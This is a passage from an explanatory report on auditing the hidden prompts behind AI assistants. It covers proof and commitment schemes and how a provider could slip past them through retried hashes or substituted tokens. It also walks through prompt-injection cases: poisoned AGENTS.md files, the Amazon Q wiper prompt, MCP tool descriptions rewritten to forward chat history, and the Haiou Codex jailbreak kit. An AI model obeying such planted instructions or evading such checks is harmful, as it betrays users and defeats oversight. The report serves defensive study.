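In this method, the provider commits to numbers from every block of the model instead of only the last layer. The verifier then chooses a few positions. The provider reveals the numbers at those positions and proves that they belong to the commitment. The verifier recomputes them from the weights and the committed inputs. She still needs the weights and the prompt but doesn't have to run the whole model. In the same tests, TOPLOC's verifier used 71 gigabytes of GPU memory, while this method's verifier used none.

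For a 13-billion-parameter model that took 10.2 seconds to answer, the method added 98.6 milliseconds for the provider and 12 milliseconds for the verifier. The provider's overhead stayed below 1% on three newer models.

The detection rates need independent confirmation, because the researchers designed both the method and many of the attacks. Their reported detection rate of 0% for a verifier who stores the entire last layer is also hard to explain, because TOPLOC keeps only 128 numbers from that layer and has a detection rate of 82.59%. Ong and colleagues had reported no errors for the same full-layer comparison.

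Checking only some layers also lets a provider that can predict the verifier's choices alter the other layers without being caught. Always checking the layers with the most influence on the answer is predictable in this way, but only 3.98% of attacks then both changed the answer and escaped detection, compared with 10.62% when the verifier chose layers at random. Baser and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. Their method also depends on a one-time setup with secret numbers that somebody must destroy afterwards, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

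### Proving an answer without revealing the prompt

A verifier can check a zero-knowledge proof without the weights or the hidden prompt. The operator first publishes a commitment to both. For each answer, it proves that the committed model, given the committed prompt and the passenger's question, produced that answer. The passenger's software checks the proof against the published commitment.

In simplified form, the prover writes each step of the calculation as an equation and packs the intermediate values into polynomials. If a step is wrong, two polynomials that ought to be identical are different. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, or about 2²⁰. If the verifier picks a point at random from 2¹⁹² possibilities, the chance that it hides the error is at most

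2²⁰ / 2¹⁹² = 2⁻¹⁷²

The prover keeps the prompt secret by mixing random numbers into the hidden values, so what it reveals could equally have come from another prompt.

These equations are exact, but a running model rounds its arithmetic. Expressing every rounding step as an equation takes a lot of computation, so early systems proved the computation of a whole-number version of the model, which can behave differently from the deployed one. Song cites SLP, a 2026 system by Lim and Yong, whose whole-number version of a model ranked the same word as most likely as the 32-bit version did only about 85% of the time.

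The operator then has to serve the approximation or accept that it can't prove some honest answers. Failed proofs also leak information, because whether a proof fails depends on the hidden calculation. If the proof fails for one honest answer in 2²⁰ (about a million), someone who sends that many requests has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Speed is the other obstacle. Yuan and colleagues ruled out zero-knowledge proofs for their volunteer network partly because zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 13 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model. They compared the volunteers' answers with one another instead. Ong and colleagues treat such a proof as covering a single token, in which case proving a 2,000-token answer would take weeks. They also list the 13 minutes as the time to check a proof, but the other papers give it as the time to create one, and Baser and colleagues put checking at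 about 4 seconds.

FlashProve, a 2026 system by Rinberg, Allain and colleagues, handles a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Song, it takes about 72 times as long per GPU as an ordinary system takes to read the same text. It too proves the computation of a whole-number version of the model, and it doesn't cover hidden prompts.

### FlashProve-Next

Song's *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint dated November 2026, is a separate project despite the name. Its published commitment, called model_id, covers the weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and templates, and the rule and secret key for choosing words. The procedure has five steps:

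1. The provider publishes model_id with a one-time proof that the commitment is well formed.
2. The model answers requests in its normal arithmetic while the software records the inputs and outputs of each operation.
3. Once the answer is complete, the provider commits to this record.
4. A random challenge selects a sample of operations and tokens. The provider can't know the sample before it has committed to the record and the answer.
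5. The provider proves that each sampled operation is correct within the rounding error allowed for it, and that each sampled token follows the committed rule.

Each check starts from the recorded inputs of a single operation, so rounding errors don't accumulate across the model. This lets Song avoid the whole-number approximation.

The sampling works because large-scale cheating is hard to miss. By the same reasoning as for outside tests, k independent samples all miss a bad fraction s of the work with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, so the chance of catching it is

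1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With s = 0.5 and k = 10, this gives 1 − 1/1,024, or 99.9%. With s = 0.1, the verifier catches the cheating only 65% of the time with ten samples and needs 66 to reach 99.9%.

In one mode, the software derives the sample from a hash of the committed record, so nobody has to supply the randomness. But the provider can then change a random value in the record, see which sample results, and try again until the sample misses its cheating. Ten samples would be too few even if the provider cheated on half of its work, because each attempt would have a 1-in-1,024 chance of escaping detection, which gives a 62% chance of success within 1,000 attempts. Song therefore allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and takes 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in total. In the other mode, a client or auditor supplies the randomness after receiving the commitment, and 153 samples are enough for a somewhat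 weaker guarantee.

Song tested the second mode on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Creating the proof took 450 seconds of GPU time, or 570 seconds with preparation, while generating the answer took 5.5 seconds. The proof was 8 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in 10.8 seconds. In an earlier version with 315 samples on a less powerful GPU, the whole process took 3,878 seconds.

If the airline proved all 50 answers it gives each minute, at 570 seconds per proof, it would need about 475 GPUs, even for a model much smaller than those behind most commercial chatbots. Song also tested a model with 4 billion parameters, but with only six samples, far too few for the stated guarantee. To reduce the computation, Song suggests proving at most 1% of answers. At that rate, proving would still use about as much computing power as answering.

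Editing the prompt is slow too, because the current version has to repeat the one-time proof, even though the weights' commitment can stay the same. That proof took just over an hour on the small model, so an engineer who corrected a harmful instruction would have to wait that long before the new prompt had a valid proof.

### Does the proof show which prompt wrote the answer?

Song says that the commitment blocks the use of a different system prompt, without relying on samples. This is true of the prompt recorded in the proof, because every proof includes the complete hidden prompt in its calculation and the provider can't enter another one. In a test, the checking program accepted the one honest proof and rejected all 13 altered ones, including one with a changed hidden prompt.

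But the provider could generate the answer under another prompt and then run the model over the committed prompt and the finished text, as it could with TOPLOC. Song calls the equivalent trick with a cheaper model "laundering" and relies on the token samples to catch it. Catching a swapped prompt would then depend on how many substituted tokens the system tolerates.

Song writes that at the default settings, a provider could substitute just under half of the generated tokens in every answer and still be accepted. That is the limit of the formal guarantee, but the sampling formula suggests that the system would usually catch substitution on that scale. A proof fails if any sampled token breaks the rule, so the chance that one attempt passes is (1 − s)ᵏ. The second column below uses the 51 token samples from the 450-second test, and the third uses the 105 from the 315-sample mode.

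| Share of tokens substituted | Chance of passing with 51 samples | Chance of passing with 105 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 10% | 0.46% | 0.0016% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 0.46% |
| 1% | 60% | 35% |

The small shares are the relevant ones for a hidden instruction. Once an answer has begun with "voucher", most of the following words are likely under either prompt, because the model continues from the text so far. The voucher sentence might therefore change only one choice in a 100-token answer. With 51 samples, that answer has a 60% chance of passing the check. With 105 samples, a provider that can retry would need about three attempts on average to pass.

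Song explicitly excludes such small changes, made after the provider has run the full computation. The default limits target providers that cheat to save computing power, but an airline that wants passengers to take vouchers would willingly pay for the full computation. Song also excludes an elaborate attack in which the provider blanks out the earlier text partway through the model while most local checks still pass. This attack could weaken the committed prompt's influence on the answer, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

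Lowering the limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work, but it still leaves nine tokens in a 100-token answer outside the guarantee.

The odds improve over many answers. Suppose an auditor picks 1% of answers at random after the airline has committed to them, and each answer under the voucher sentence contains one substituted token in 100. With 51 samples, the chance of catching any given answer is

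0.01 × (1 − 0.99⁵¹) ≈ 0.004

The auditor has a 55% chance of catching at least one of 200 such answers and a 98% chance of catching at least one of 1,000. The airline could run the voucher sentence for a few minutes with little risk of being caught, but probably not for a month.

All these results come from a preprint by a single author, Song, who also ran all the tests. Song has published the code, so others can repeat them. Computer-checked mathematics supports part of the design, including the sample counts, but it doesn't yet connect the actual program to the mathematical model. The newer, faster version still lacks a full proof that it keeps secrets. The tests used short texts. In the only proof whose prompt length Song reports, the hidden prompt had 11 tokens, while the chatbot prompts extracted by the Icelandic hobbyist had thousands of words.

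### Costs and trust compared

| Method | What the verifier needs | Extra time for the operator | Time to check | Size of the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Weights, full prompt and a GPU | 0.26 ms per token | 81 ms | 13 billion parameters |
| TensorCommitments | Weights and full prompt | 98.6 ms per answer | 12 ms | 13 billion |
| zkLLM | Commitment to the weights, and full prompt | About 13 minutes | About 4 s | 13 billion |
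| FlashProve-Next | Commitment, user's request and answer | 450 s per answer, plus preparation | 10.8 s | 0.6 billion |

None of these methods relies on a chip maker's keys, but each requires trust in something else. With a rerun, the passenger has to trust whoever holds the weights and the prompt on her behalf, and that person learns the operator's secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody needs access on her behalf, but she relies on cryptographic assumptions and on a large, new program that few people have examined.

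She also has to know that her model_id is the one everyone else received, which a transparency log with witnesses could show.

Song's design also assumes that the company running the model holds the secret prompt. The airline rents its model, so it sends its prompt to the supplier as part of a request. A verifier needs to see that request to check the proof. To keep the prompt hidden from the passenger, the supplier would have to include it in the commitment and publish a separate model_id for the airline.

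For now, reruns are the practical choice for an airline that wants to check a supplier of open models. An operator with a closed model and a secret prompt could use proofs to audit small systems occasionally, but hardly to check every answer from a large one.

### A hidden prompt can be constant and still be harmful

The airline's proofs would be valid even if its prompt had contained the voucher sentence from the start. The passenger would learn that the same hidden text applied to her and to everyone else with that model_id, but not that it steered them all towards vouchers.

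The same problem exists for weights. Song cites Hollow-LLM, a 2026 attack by Gong, Liu and Li, in which a provider commits to a nominally large model but fills much of it with weights that require almost no computation. The proofs are valid because the answers do come from the committed weights, but customers are mistaken about what the provider committed to.

As with an attested prompt, the passenger therefore needs an auditor's signed statement about what the text contains. The airline could also prove a narrow property of the text without revealing it, for example that it doesn't contain the word "voucher". But an author could evade that test by writing "travel credit" instead.

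If the airline later changes its prompt, model_id changes too, but Song's scheme is designed to hide the reason. A new model_id could mean that the airline has added the voucher sentence, fixed a typo, updated the weights or replaced the secret key. The old statement applies only to answers given under the old model_id, unless the auditor reads the prompt again after every change.

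## Instructions that arrive while the system is running

Reruns and proofs require an agreed prompt to test against. But an AI agent, a model that calls tools and continues working with the results, receives part of its prompt while it runs, so nobody can write down the whole text in advance. If the airline turns its refund assistant into an agent that also reads emails and looks up hotel bookings, the assistant may act on sentences that never appeared in the repository, the manifest or the measured image.

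### Who can write to the prompt

Programming agents read instructions from the folder they work in. A file called AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code, describes the project and how the agent should behave in it. Claude Code loads its file at the start of every session, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026). *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the code editor VS Code adds AGENTS.md to every request to its chat assistant. It also says that the file's contents survive when the software summarises a long conversation, and that reviewers rarely examine the file as closely as other configuration.

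Other instructions come with tools. Many agents connect to external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server supplies the tool descriptions, and the agent's software (the client) passes them to the model. Agents can also use skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions for a particular kind of task.

| Source | Who can write it | Versioned? | When it enters the prompt |
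|---|---|---|---|
| Project instruction file | Anyone who can change the folder, including software installed there | Yes if it is in the repository, usually not if it is elsewhere on the computer | At the start of a session or with every request |
| Skill | Its publisher, and anyone who can edit the installed copy | Depends on where the user got it | Usually a summary at the start and the full text on use |
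| Tool description | Whoever runs the tool server | Not in the public MCP registry | When the client asks the server for its tools |
| Stored memory | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it saves | Rarely | In later sessions |
| Retrieved page | The page's author, and sometimes people who comment on it | Rarely | After a search, in the middle of a task |
| Another agent's message | The other agent, and anyone who can influence what it reads | Rarely | On arrival |

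An instruction can pass through several of these sources. An email might lead the assistant to save a note that it reads a month later, when the email is gone. *Bad Memory* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a July 2026 paper by Gadgil, Alexander, Sunku and Roesner of the University of Washington, who found that instructions already stored in memory files succeeded where instructions from outside failed. Installed software can also write instruction files. NVIDIA's security testers showed that a malicious software package could plant an AGENTS.md file for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. They acknowledged that an attacker who can do this can already run code on the machine.

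### Three changes and who noticed them

In July 2025 Amazon released a version of its programming assistant, Amazon Q, that contained an outsider's instruction to wipe data. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), a person who claimed responsibility said they had proposed a change to the public repository on 13 July, received administrator credentials and added the instruction, which went out in official version 1.84.0 on 17 July. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times across all versions.

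AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an overly permissive access token in the build configuration. The release process then automatically included the malicious commit, but a syntax error kept it from running. According to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), Amazon learned of the change only when security researchers reported it on 23 July. The company released a clean version the next day. AWS also published the hash of the compromised version, 1.84.0, so that customers could find copies of it, though six days earlier the same hash would have identified the file as Amazon's genuine release.

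A tool server can change a tool's description without a release, whereas Amazon Q's instruction went through one. In April 2025 Beurer-Kellner (2025) warned that a popular tool could become malicious weeks after users had come to trust it, because clients fetch descriptions again while they run. The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a tool whose description was harmless on first launch but on the second instructed the agent to forward the user's chat history. A user of such a client would have received no warning of the change. PolicyLayer, which sells security products for MCP, describes the demonstration as research, with no real users affected.

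The third case is Haiou, a free package for people who want to bypass Codex's safety limits. In November 2026 the security company Check Point reported that Haiou also rewrites the instructions Codex applies in every session, so a user who types "hello" can get an advertisement for a service that passes requests on to AI models. Check Point calls this "prompt adware". The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026) notes that users on GitHub had starred the package 403 times and copied its repository 77 times since 10 July. A graphical settings tool for Codex also includes Haiou, so some people may have installed it without looking for a jailbreak.

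Check Point's researchers found the advertisement while they were studying the jailbreak. Drimel (2026) writes in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* that the company saw no data theft and had no indication that the advertised service was malicious. He is more concerned that the same method could bias technical advice without the user noticing. A slight preference for one supplier would be much harder to spot than an advertisement in reply to a greeting, or Grok's remarks about South Africa in answers about baseball.

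### Pinning a description and asking again

A client can pin a tool description by storing its hash when the user approves it, then checking that hash against a new one each time the server sends the description again. In the refund assistant's manifest, the description "issue payment" has the toy hash 877. If the server later sends "issue voucher", the client computes 685, stops using the tool and asks the user to approve it again.

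MCP does not require this check. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains that the protocol ties the user's approval only to the tool's name, so a server can keep the name and change everything else. The paper recommends pinning the hash, as package managers do for software. According to *MCP-38*, a threat catalogue from March 2026, clients at that time did not alert users when a definition changed. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* adds that clients don't log such changes by default, which would leave the airline's engineers with no record to search after a complaint.

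*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports the largest count of changes. It covers the full public MCP registry as collected in August 2026, with 21,643 servers and up to a year of version history. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or address. In 40.6% of the 8,900, at least one change was silent, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. About 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name, and the protocol does not notify existing users of such a move.

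Bharti's study found a lower rate of change, but the two results are closer than they look. According to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), Bharti followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that only 8.6% ever rewrote their descriptions. Kraishan's 40.6% comes to about 3,600 servers, or 17% of the registry, and covers a longer period and more kinds of change. Neither study measured tool descriptions, the text that matters most here, because servers send them directly to the client and the registry doesn't store them.

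Most changes are probably harmless, so a client that asks for approval again after every change will raise mostly false alarms. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined about 31,000 tools from four registries and flagged suspicious descriptions on only 18 servers, some of which seemed careless rather than hostile. Kraishan's 8,900 servers published 37,160 updates after their first versions, or about four each. If an airline used ten such servers, someone would have to review roughly 40 updates a year, and might soon approve them without reading them.

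*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) recommends tying each approval to the exact content and checking all servers at regular intervals, rather than rechecking only the servers that change most often. In Bharti's data, the most active 5% of servers made 61% of the changes, so rechecking only those would miss the other 39%.

Pinning also leaves the tool's behaviour unchecked. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a test in which researchers repeated identical requests to 16 real servers after 24 hours. Twelve tools gave different results, four of them by more than their normal variation. Results can change for legitimate reasons, as with a weather tool, so a client can't simply block every tool whose answers change.

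A user may approve a folder without approving the instruction files in it. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). The article describes one such file, found on a Forever Security customer's computer, that contained an instruction to install a malicious package. Forever's researchers looked for the source of the instruction only after the company's software had blocked the package. Nobody knew how the file had got there. In the researchers' own tests, Codex carried out the file's instruction in more than 90% of attempts.

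OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened the approval step for a project the user opens for the first time. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI fixed a flaw that let Codex run commands from a project's configuration without asking the user. Biuroprasowe.pl's *Alarm dla deweloperów* reports that Anthropic strengthened Claude Code's warnings and stopped it from starting outside tools before the user agrees. These changes protect someone who opens a project that is already hostile, but a project that turns hostile later is a separate problem. Discussing the Codex flaw in Security Buzz's *The Codex Trap*, Diana Kelley of the security company Noma noted that Codex had no way to recheck whether the configured actions had changed over time.

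### Signatures and verified publishers

The publisher of a skill or tool can sign it, as the airline signs its releases, and the client can remember the publisher's key and refuse updates signed with any other. A registry can also confirm who the publisher is. These methods already exist, and *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) mentions signed skill catalogues and Sigstore. Kraishan says signing and build provenance are largely absent from the MCP ecosystem, though he gives this as background and did not measure it.

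Without a verified publisher, users may choose a tool because it is popular. Kraishan's scan suggests that this helps only a little, since serious security findings were only slightly less common in projects with many GitHub stars. Manual checks confirmed just 56% of the scanner's findings. Verification would expose an impostor who uses a known company's name, but it would not stop a real company from moving its server to a new host or rewriting its descriptions, because the company can sign those changes itself.

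An operator could at least record which texts it relied on. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes an inventory that includes each tool server's interface text. The airline could add these texts to its manifest and keep their hashes next to those of its own template. An auditor could then see which texts the airline had accepted, but she would still have to judge what they might make the assistant do.

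Code signing deals with programs, whose effects depend on how a computer executes them. *MCPGuard* (2025) points out that in MCP, the risk shifts to how a model interprets text. The model may treat a sentence in a tool description as an order, even though the user sees the description as documentation.

Even for ordinary code, a signature is weak evidence of behaviour. Aun and colleagues built a signed text-recognition tool that worked as advertised but kept documents from earlier requests and secretly included them in later ones. They ran it under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a Meta security program that limits which files and internet addresses a tool can use. The tool leaked data in all three trials under each of the program's seven settings, because it sent the data only to an allowed address. In the same experiment, the program's address controls blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address.

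### Labelling each part of the prompt

Software can also track where each part of the prompt came from. The roles in OpenAI's interface do this in a simple way, by distinguishing the developer's messages from the user's. More detailed labels could mark a passage as a tool's reply, a saved memory or a page from the public web.

A label in the prompt is only more text, so the model may give a sentence marked "outside document" less weight or follow it anyway. Two research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, therefore also use labels outside the model. According to Aun and colleagues, these systems label each tool reply based on the tool and the inputs of the current call, then block the reply from going anywhere its label does not permit. The airline could apply the same principle to let text from a web page appear in an answer but never trigger a payment.

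These labels can be wrong. If a tool secretly keeps a confidential document and returns part of it in a later reply, the system labels that reply based on the later request. Aun and colleagues report a case in which CaMeL labelled such a reply public. To prevent this, they run each call in temporary copies of the tool and give each copy only the data that its destination is allowed to receive. They detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, while other defences and a reduced version of their own leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. The design prevents leaks through hidden code but does not stop a model from obeying an instruction in a document, a problem they leave to systems such as CaMeL and FIDES.

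### When every file verifies

Suppose the airline's training department writes a handbook for its telephone staff. One page tells them to offer a travel voucher before mentioning a cash refund. The department signs the page, and somebody adds the handbook to the documents that the refund assistant can search. When a passenger asks about a refund, the search finds this page because its wording resembles her question. The assistant offers her a voucher first, even though VOUCHER_FIRST is off.

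In the toy version, let the prompt be "You may refund" and the handbook page "voucher first". An engineer investigates the answer and finds:

| Check | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Release manifest | 969 | 969 |
| State of VOUCHER_FIRST | 043 (false) | 043 |
| Description of the payment tool | 877 | 877 |
| Handbook page, signed by the training department | 874 | 874 |
| Rendered prompt, the template followed by the page | 192 | 192 |
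| Label on the page | Retrieved document | Retrieved document |

The training department wrote the page, and nobody has tampered with anything. The department was entitled to tell telephone staff what to offer, but it had no authority over the refund assistant, and none of the six checks tests whether the author of an instruction has that authority.

The airline can't solve this by telling the assistant never to follow retrieved text, because the assistant has to apply the conditions of carriage, which are also retrieved. If those conditions require passengers to apply in writing, that rule should determine the answer. Both documents have valid signatures, carry the same label and contain instructions for the reader, so only a decision by the airline makes one of them binding on the assistant.

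The airline could record that decision in a reviewed file stating that the legal department's documents can set refund terms and the training department's cannot. This would make signatures more useful, because the software could use them to identify which department wrote each page and leave out pages from departments without that authority. Someone would still have to write a rule for every source, including tools and websites the airline doesn't control. A single document may also mix both kinds of text, for instance if the legal department adds a note for telephone staff to the conditions.

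Even a correct rule doesn't show how much weight the model gave each sentence. In Check Point's tests, Claude Code recognised Haiou's instruction as attempted manipulation and declined to follow it, while Codex displayed the advertisement. The instruction file would have had the same hash in both cases.

The engineer can estimate the page's effect by running the same question with and without it. Suppose the page has the same effect as the voucher sentence in the earlier example, so the chance that the answer begins with "refund" falls from 80% to 30%. The passenger's answer began with "voucher", so the random number that decided its first word was at least 0.30. Without the page, the same number would have produced "refund" if it was below 0.80:

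(0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.71

There is therefore a 71% chance that the page changed the first word of her answer. If the log includes the random number, the engineer can find out whether it did. Otherwise the records prove that the sentence was in the prompt, but there is still a 29% chance that the assistant would have begun with the voucher anyway.

For the decisions that matter most, the airline can rely on an ordinary program instead of the model's judgement. The program could put the cash option at the top of every refund answer, regardless of what is in the handbook or any other document. But the airline would have to anticipate each such decision, and it added a language model partly to handle questions it had not anticipated.

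## Following single changes from approval to answer

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's assistant for a refund, is offered a voucher instead, and wants to know whether anyone approved the instructions behind that answer. Review records, manifests, hardware reports and receipts each document part of the process from approval to answer, so the airline has to link them.

### The joined chain

In the toy version, the airline has a reviewed commit, 428, and a release whose manifest has the hash 969. Its gateway runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the measurement stands at 976 once the gateway has loaded. Before the gateway uses any file in the release, it adds the manifest's hash to the measurement:

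976 × 31 + 969 = 31,225, which leaves 225

| Link | What it claims | What a verifier needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed commit, 428 | Two people approved these files | The hosting service's approval record, and a copy of 428 from outside the airline |
| Signed manifest, 969, with build provenance | The release contains the files in commit 428 | The provenance and the build service's public key |
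| Measured release, 225 | A TEE started this gateway with this manifest | The hardware report and the chip maker's certificates |
| Published reference value, 225 | This measurement belongs to the published gateway and manifest | The gateway's source code, the manifest and the log's witnessed root |
| Key bound to the report | Only the measured gateway can sign with this key | A report that contains her own nonce |
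| Receipt for one answer | The gateway sent this rendered prompt and got this answer | The question, the answer and a way to work out the expected prompt hash |

The passenger's software starts with the receipt, at the bottom of the table. It follows the receipt to a key, the key to a hardware report, the report to 225, and 225 to a manifest and a commit. If no valid report contains the receipt's key, the approval of commit 428 has no bearing on her answer.

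Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes two separate results: whether an action's record contains a valid authorisation, and whether the hardware evidence matches the expected state. An action can then be authorised but "contested", meaning that its authorisation is valid but the hardware evidence does not match. A single pass-or-fail result would hide this difference. In his design, the hardware signs the hash of each outcome together with the verifier's nonce. His test program accepted a good report, marked a swapped model as contested and a replayed report as expired, and rejected a forged outcome. He used a software imitation of the security chip, so the test supports the protocol but not the security of any real hardware.

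### Six changes

**An unreviewed edit in the repository.** An administrator pushes an edit containing "must" to the protected branch. A branch rule without exemptions blocks it. If the administrator is exempt, the edit has no approval record, and the deployment gate can block the release before any passenger is affected. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes such a gate for AI agents that deploy software. The gate requires signed results for the specific deployment from code review, automated tests and a security scan, and rejects the request if any result is missing or out of date. Without that gate, the airline releases a manifest with hash 703, and the measurement becomes 959. The passenger's software will not connect until the airline publishes 959 as a reference value, which may take only seconds if publication is automatic.

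An engineer saves a different prompt in a live database, and the gateway uses it instead of the file. The commit, the manifest and the measurement stay the same. Staff can find the new prompt in a complete log, probably after a complaint. The passenger can find out about the change sooner, because the prompt hash in her receipt matches none of the 94 prompts that the published template allows. She then has signed evidence that the gateway used an unpublished prompt, though she can't read that prompt.

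**An instruction hidden in a template variable.** Someone types the voucher sentence into SERVICE_NOTICE. Reviewers approved the variable long ago, so no file changes. The passenger's hash again matches none of the 94 texts, but a harmless notice would cause the same mismatch. Staff or an auditor can read the notice in the log. A signature on it would identify who signed it, but not which text it came from, a limit that *MemLineage* points out for agents' stored memories. If a model drafts the airline's notices from staff emails, the sentence could have come from any of those emails.

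**Text inserted by upstream code.** Another program adds a sentence to the prompt on its way to the model. If the program runs before the gateway hashes the prompt, the receipt covers the addition, and the passenger gets the same evidence as with the database override. If it runs at the supplier, the gateway's log and receipt contain the prompt without the addition. An auditor with the model's weights may detect the addition by recomputing the answer, provided the supplier fingerprinted the original run.

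**A different prompt for 1% of traffic.** The airline sends 1% of requests to the voucher release, whose manifest hash is 700 and whose measurement is 956. Both releases are signed, and their measurements are public. A passenger can see from her receipt which one she got. An outside tester needs hundreds of requests to be fairly sure of reaching the voucher release. An auditor with the complete log can count the answers that came from it. At 50 answers a minute, a day's log has 72,000 records, and about 720 of them contain the hash 700.

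**A harmful change that management approved.** The commercial director orders the voucher sentence, and two employees approve it. In Sokolov's terms, every answer is authorised and attested, so the objection has to come from someone who reads the wording: a passenger (if the airline publishes it), an auditor with a mandate to judge the content, or a court that obtains the log. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating signed provenance or an inventory as proof of safety or of a human's authority to approve something.

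The table covers the case where the airline publishes its template, the gateway hashes the rendered prompt, and the upstream code runs at the supplier.

| Change | Review rules | Signed release and drift check | Published prompt and outside tests | Complete log | Attested gateway with receipts | Rerun or proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed edit | Block it before the merge, unless someone is exempt | Gate refuses it if it requires the approval record | Public can read it after release | Staff can find it later | Users' software refuses it until the airline publishes the new value | Proof needs a new commitment; a rerun may miss one word |
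| Database override | Miss it | Miss it unless they cover the database | Testers may notice after many questions | Staff find the text after a complaint | Passenger sees a mismatch with her answer | Auditor sees a mismatch when she checks |
| Hidden in a variable | Miss it | Miss it | Testers may notice after many questions | Staff or auditor can read it | Mismatch means little if free text is allowed | Auditor needs the inserted text first |
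| Upstream code | Miss it | Miss it | Testers may notice after many questions | Misses it | Misses it | Auditor may detect it if the supplier fingerprinted the real run |
| 1% of traffic | Approve both versions | Accept both versions | Testers need 299 requests or more | Auditor gets an exact count | Passenger learns which version she got | Auditor detects it only if her sample includes an affected answer |
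| Approved by management | Record who approved it | Accept it | Public can read it and object | Preserves it for a court | Accepts it | Accepts it |

### Breaks between the links and their repairs

The manifest with hash 969 lists four files but no commit. The full history that ends in 428 and the shortened one that ends in 016 contain the same final files, so both produce 969. If the airline withholds the build provenance, a verifier who has only the manifest can't tell these histories apart. The repair is to add the commit as a fifth entry:

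- full history: 969 × 31 + 428 = 30,467, which leaves 467
- shortened history: 969 × 31 + 16 = 30,055, which leaves 055

Tinfoil (2025), a company that runs AI models in TEEs, puts the same information in a public log. Its build service signs an entry that names the repository, the commit and the build tools. Confidential, which also builds software for TEEs, publishes Kettle, a tool that makes packages containing signed provenance.

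A similar gap can occur before the commit if a programming agent wrote it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) discusses TRACE, a draft format for records of agent runs. A TRACE record covers the model, the policy and a hash of the tool transcript, but doesn't link the run to the commit or release it produced. An engineer who wants to know what the agent had read when it wrote "must" would have to match the two by hand.

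A manifest can also omit things that change the answer. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when developers sign a model's weights but leave its templates and settings files unsigned. Signing the whole package and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack. The airline can't sign next month's fares, but its manifest can limit what the variables may contain by setting a range for REFUND_DAYS and replacing the free text in SERVICE_NOTICE with a list of approved notices. If there are 20 approved notices and each request uses one or none, the passenger's list grows from 94 texts to 94 × 21 = 1,974, which her phone can still hash in an instant. The receipt then covers the values for her request.

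Logs can omit the configuration an agent started with. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a support agent that emails a summary to a customer's business contact. A policy program permits the action, and a signed, hash-linked log records the decision. But the log doesn't establish which model or tool descriptions the agent had when it started. Including the manifest's hash in every log record would close this gap.

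A measurement that covers only the loader is 976 with either "may" or "must". Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* describes a way to fix this. The company puts the hash of its configuration file into the command that starts the operating system, and the hardware report covers that hash. The machine then checks the file against the hash during start-up. Model weights load later, so the configuration file contains the root of a Merkle tree over the disk that holds them, and the operating system checks each block as it reads it. Anyone can recompute this root from the original weights with the tool that Tinfoil (2026) describes.

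An operator could keep its prompts on such a disk. Shiina and colleagues similarly include the hashes of the program packages, the start-up commands and the attached storage in their system's attestation. These fixes work for files that don't change while the system runs, but for the database override, the gateway itself has to reject any prompt whose hash isn't in the manifest.

A receipt that contains the template's hash, 438, instead of the rendered prompt's, 574, has the same fault as a log entry written too early, and the gateway must fix it the same way, by hashing after the last insertion. Where several programs rewrite a request, Guan proposes hashing both the request the client sent and the request the service executed, with a signed receipt from each trusted program in between. A receipt could then show which program changed 438 into 574. The client's hash can also cover the absence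 of a field, so the hashes won't match if a program adds an "instructions" field where there was none. A program that rewrites the prompt without signing a receipt can still go undetected if it runs after the last hash.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes how the airline could prove what it sent to its supplier without needing the supplier's help. The airline and an independent notary jointly run the encrypted connection to the supplier. Neither can complete it alone, but only the airline can read the messages. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange, and the airline can later reveal some parts while hiding others, such as its access key. This "web proof" would expose the airline if it had passed off a template's hash as the hash of the rendered prompt. It wouldn't show what the supplier added afterwards, and the airline could still withhold proofs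 of answers it didn't want anyone to see.

### How far published systems get

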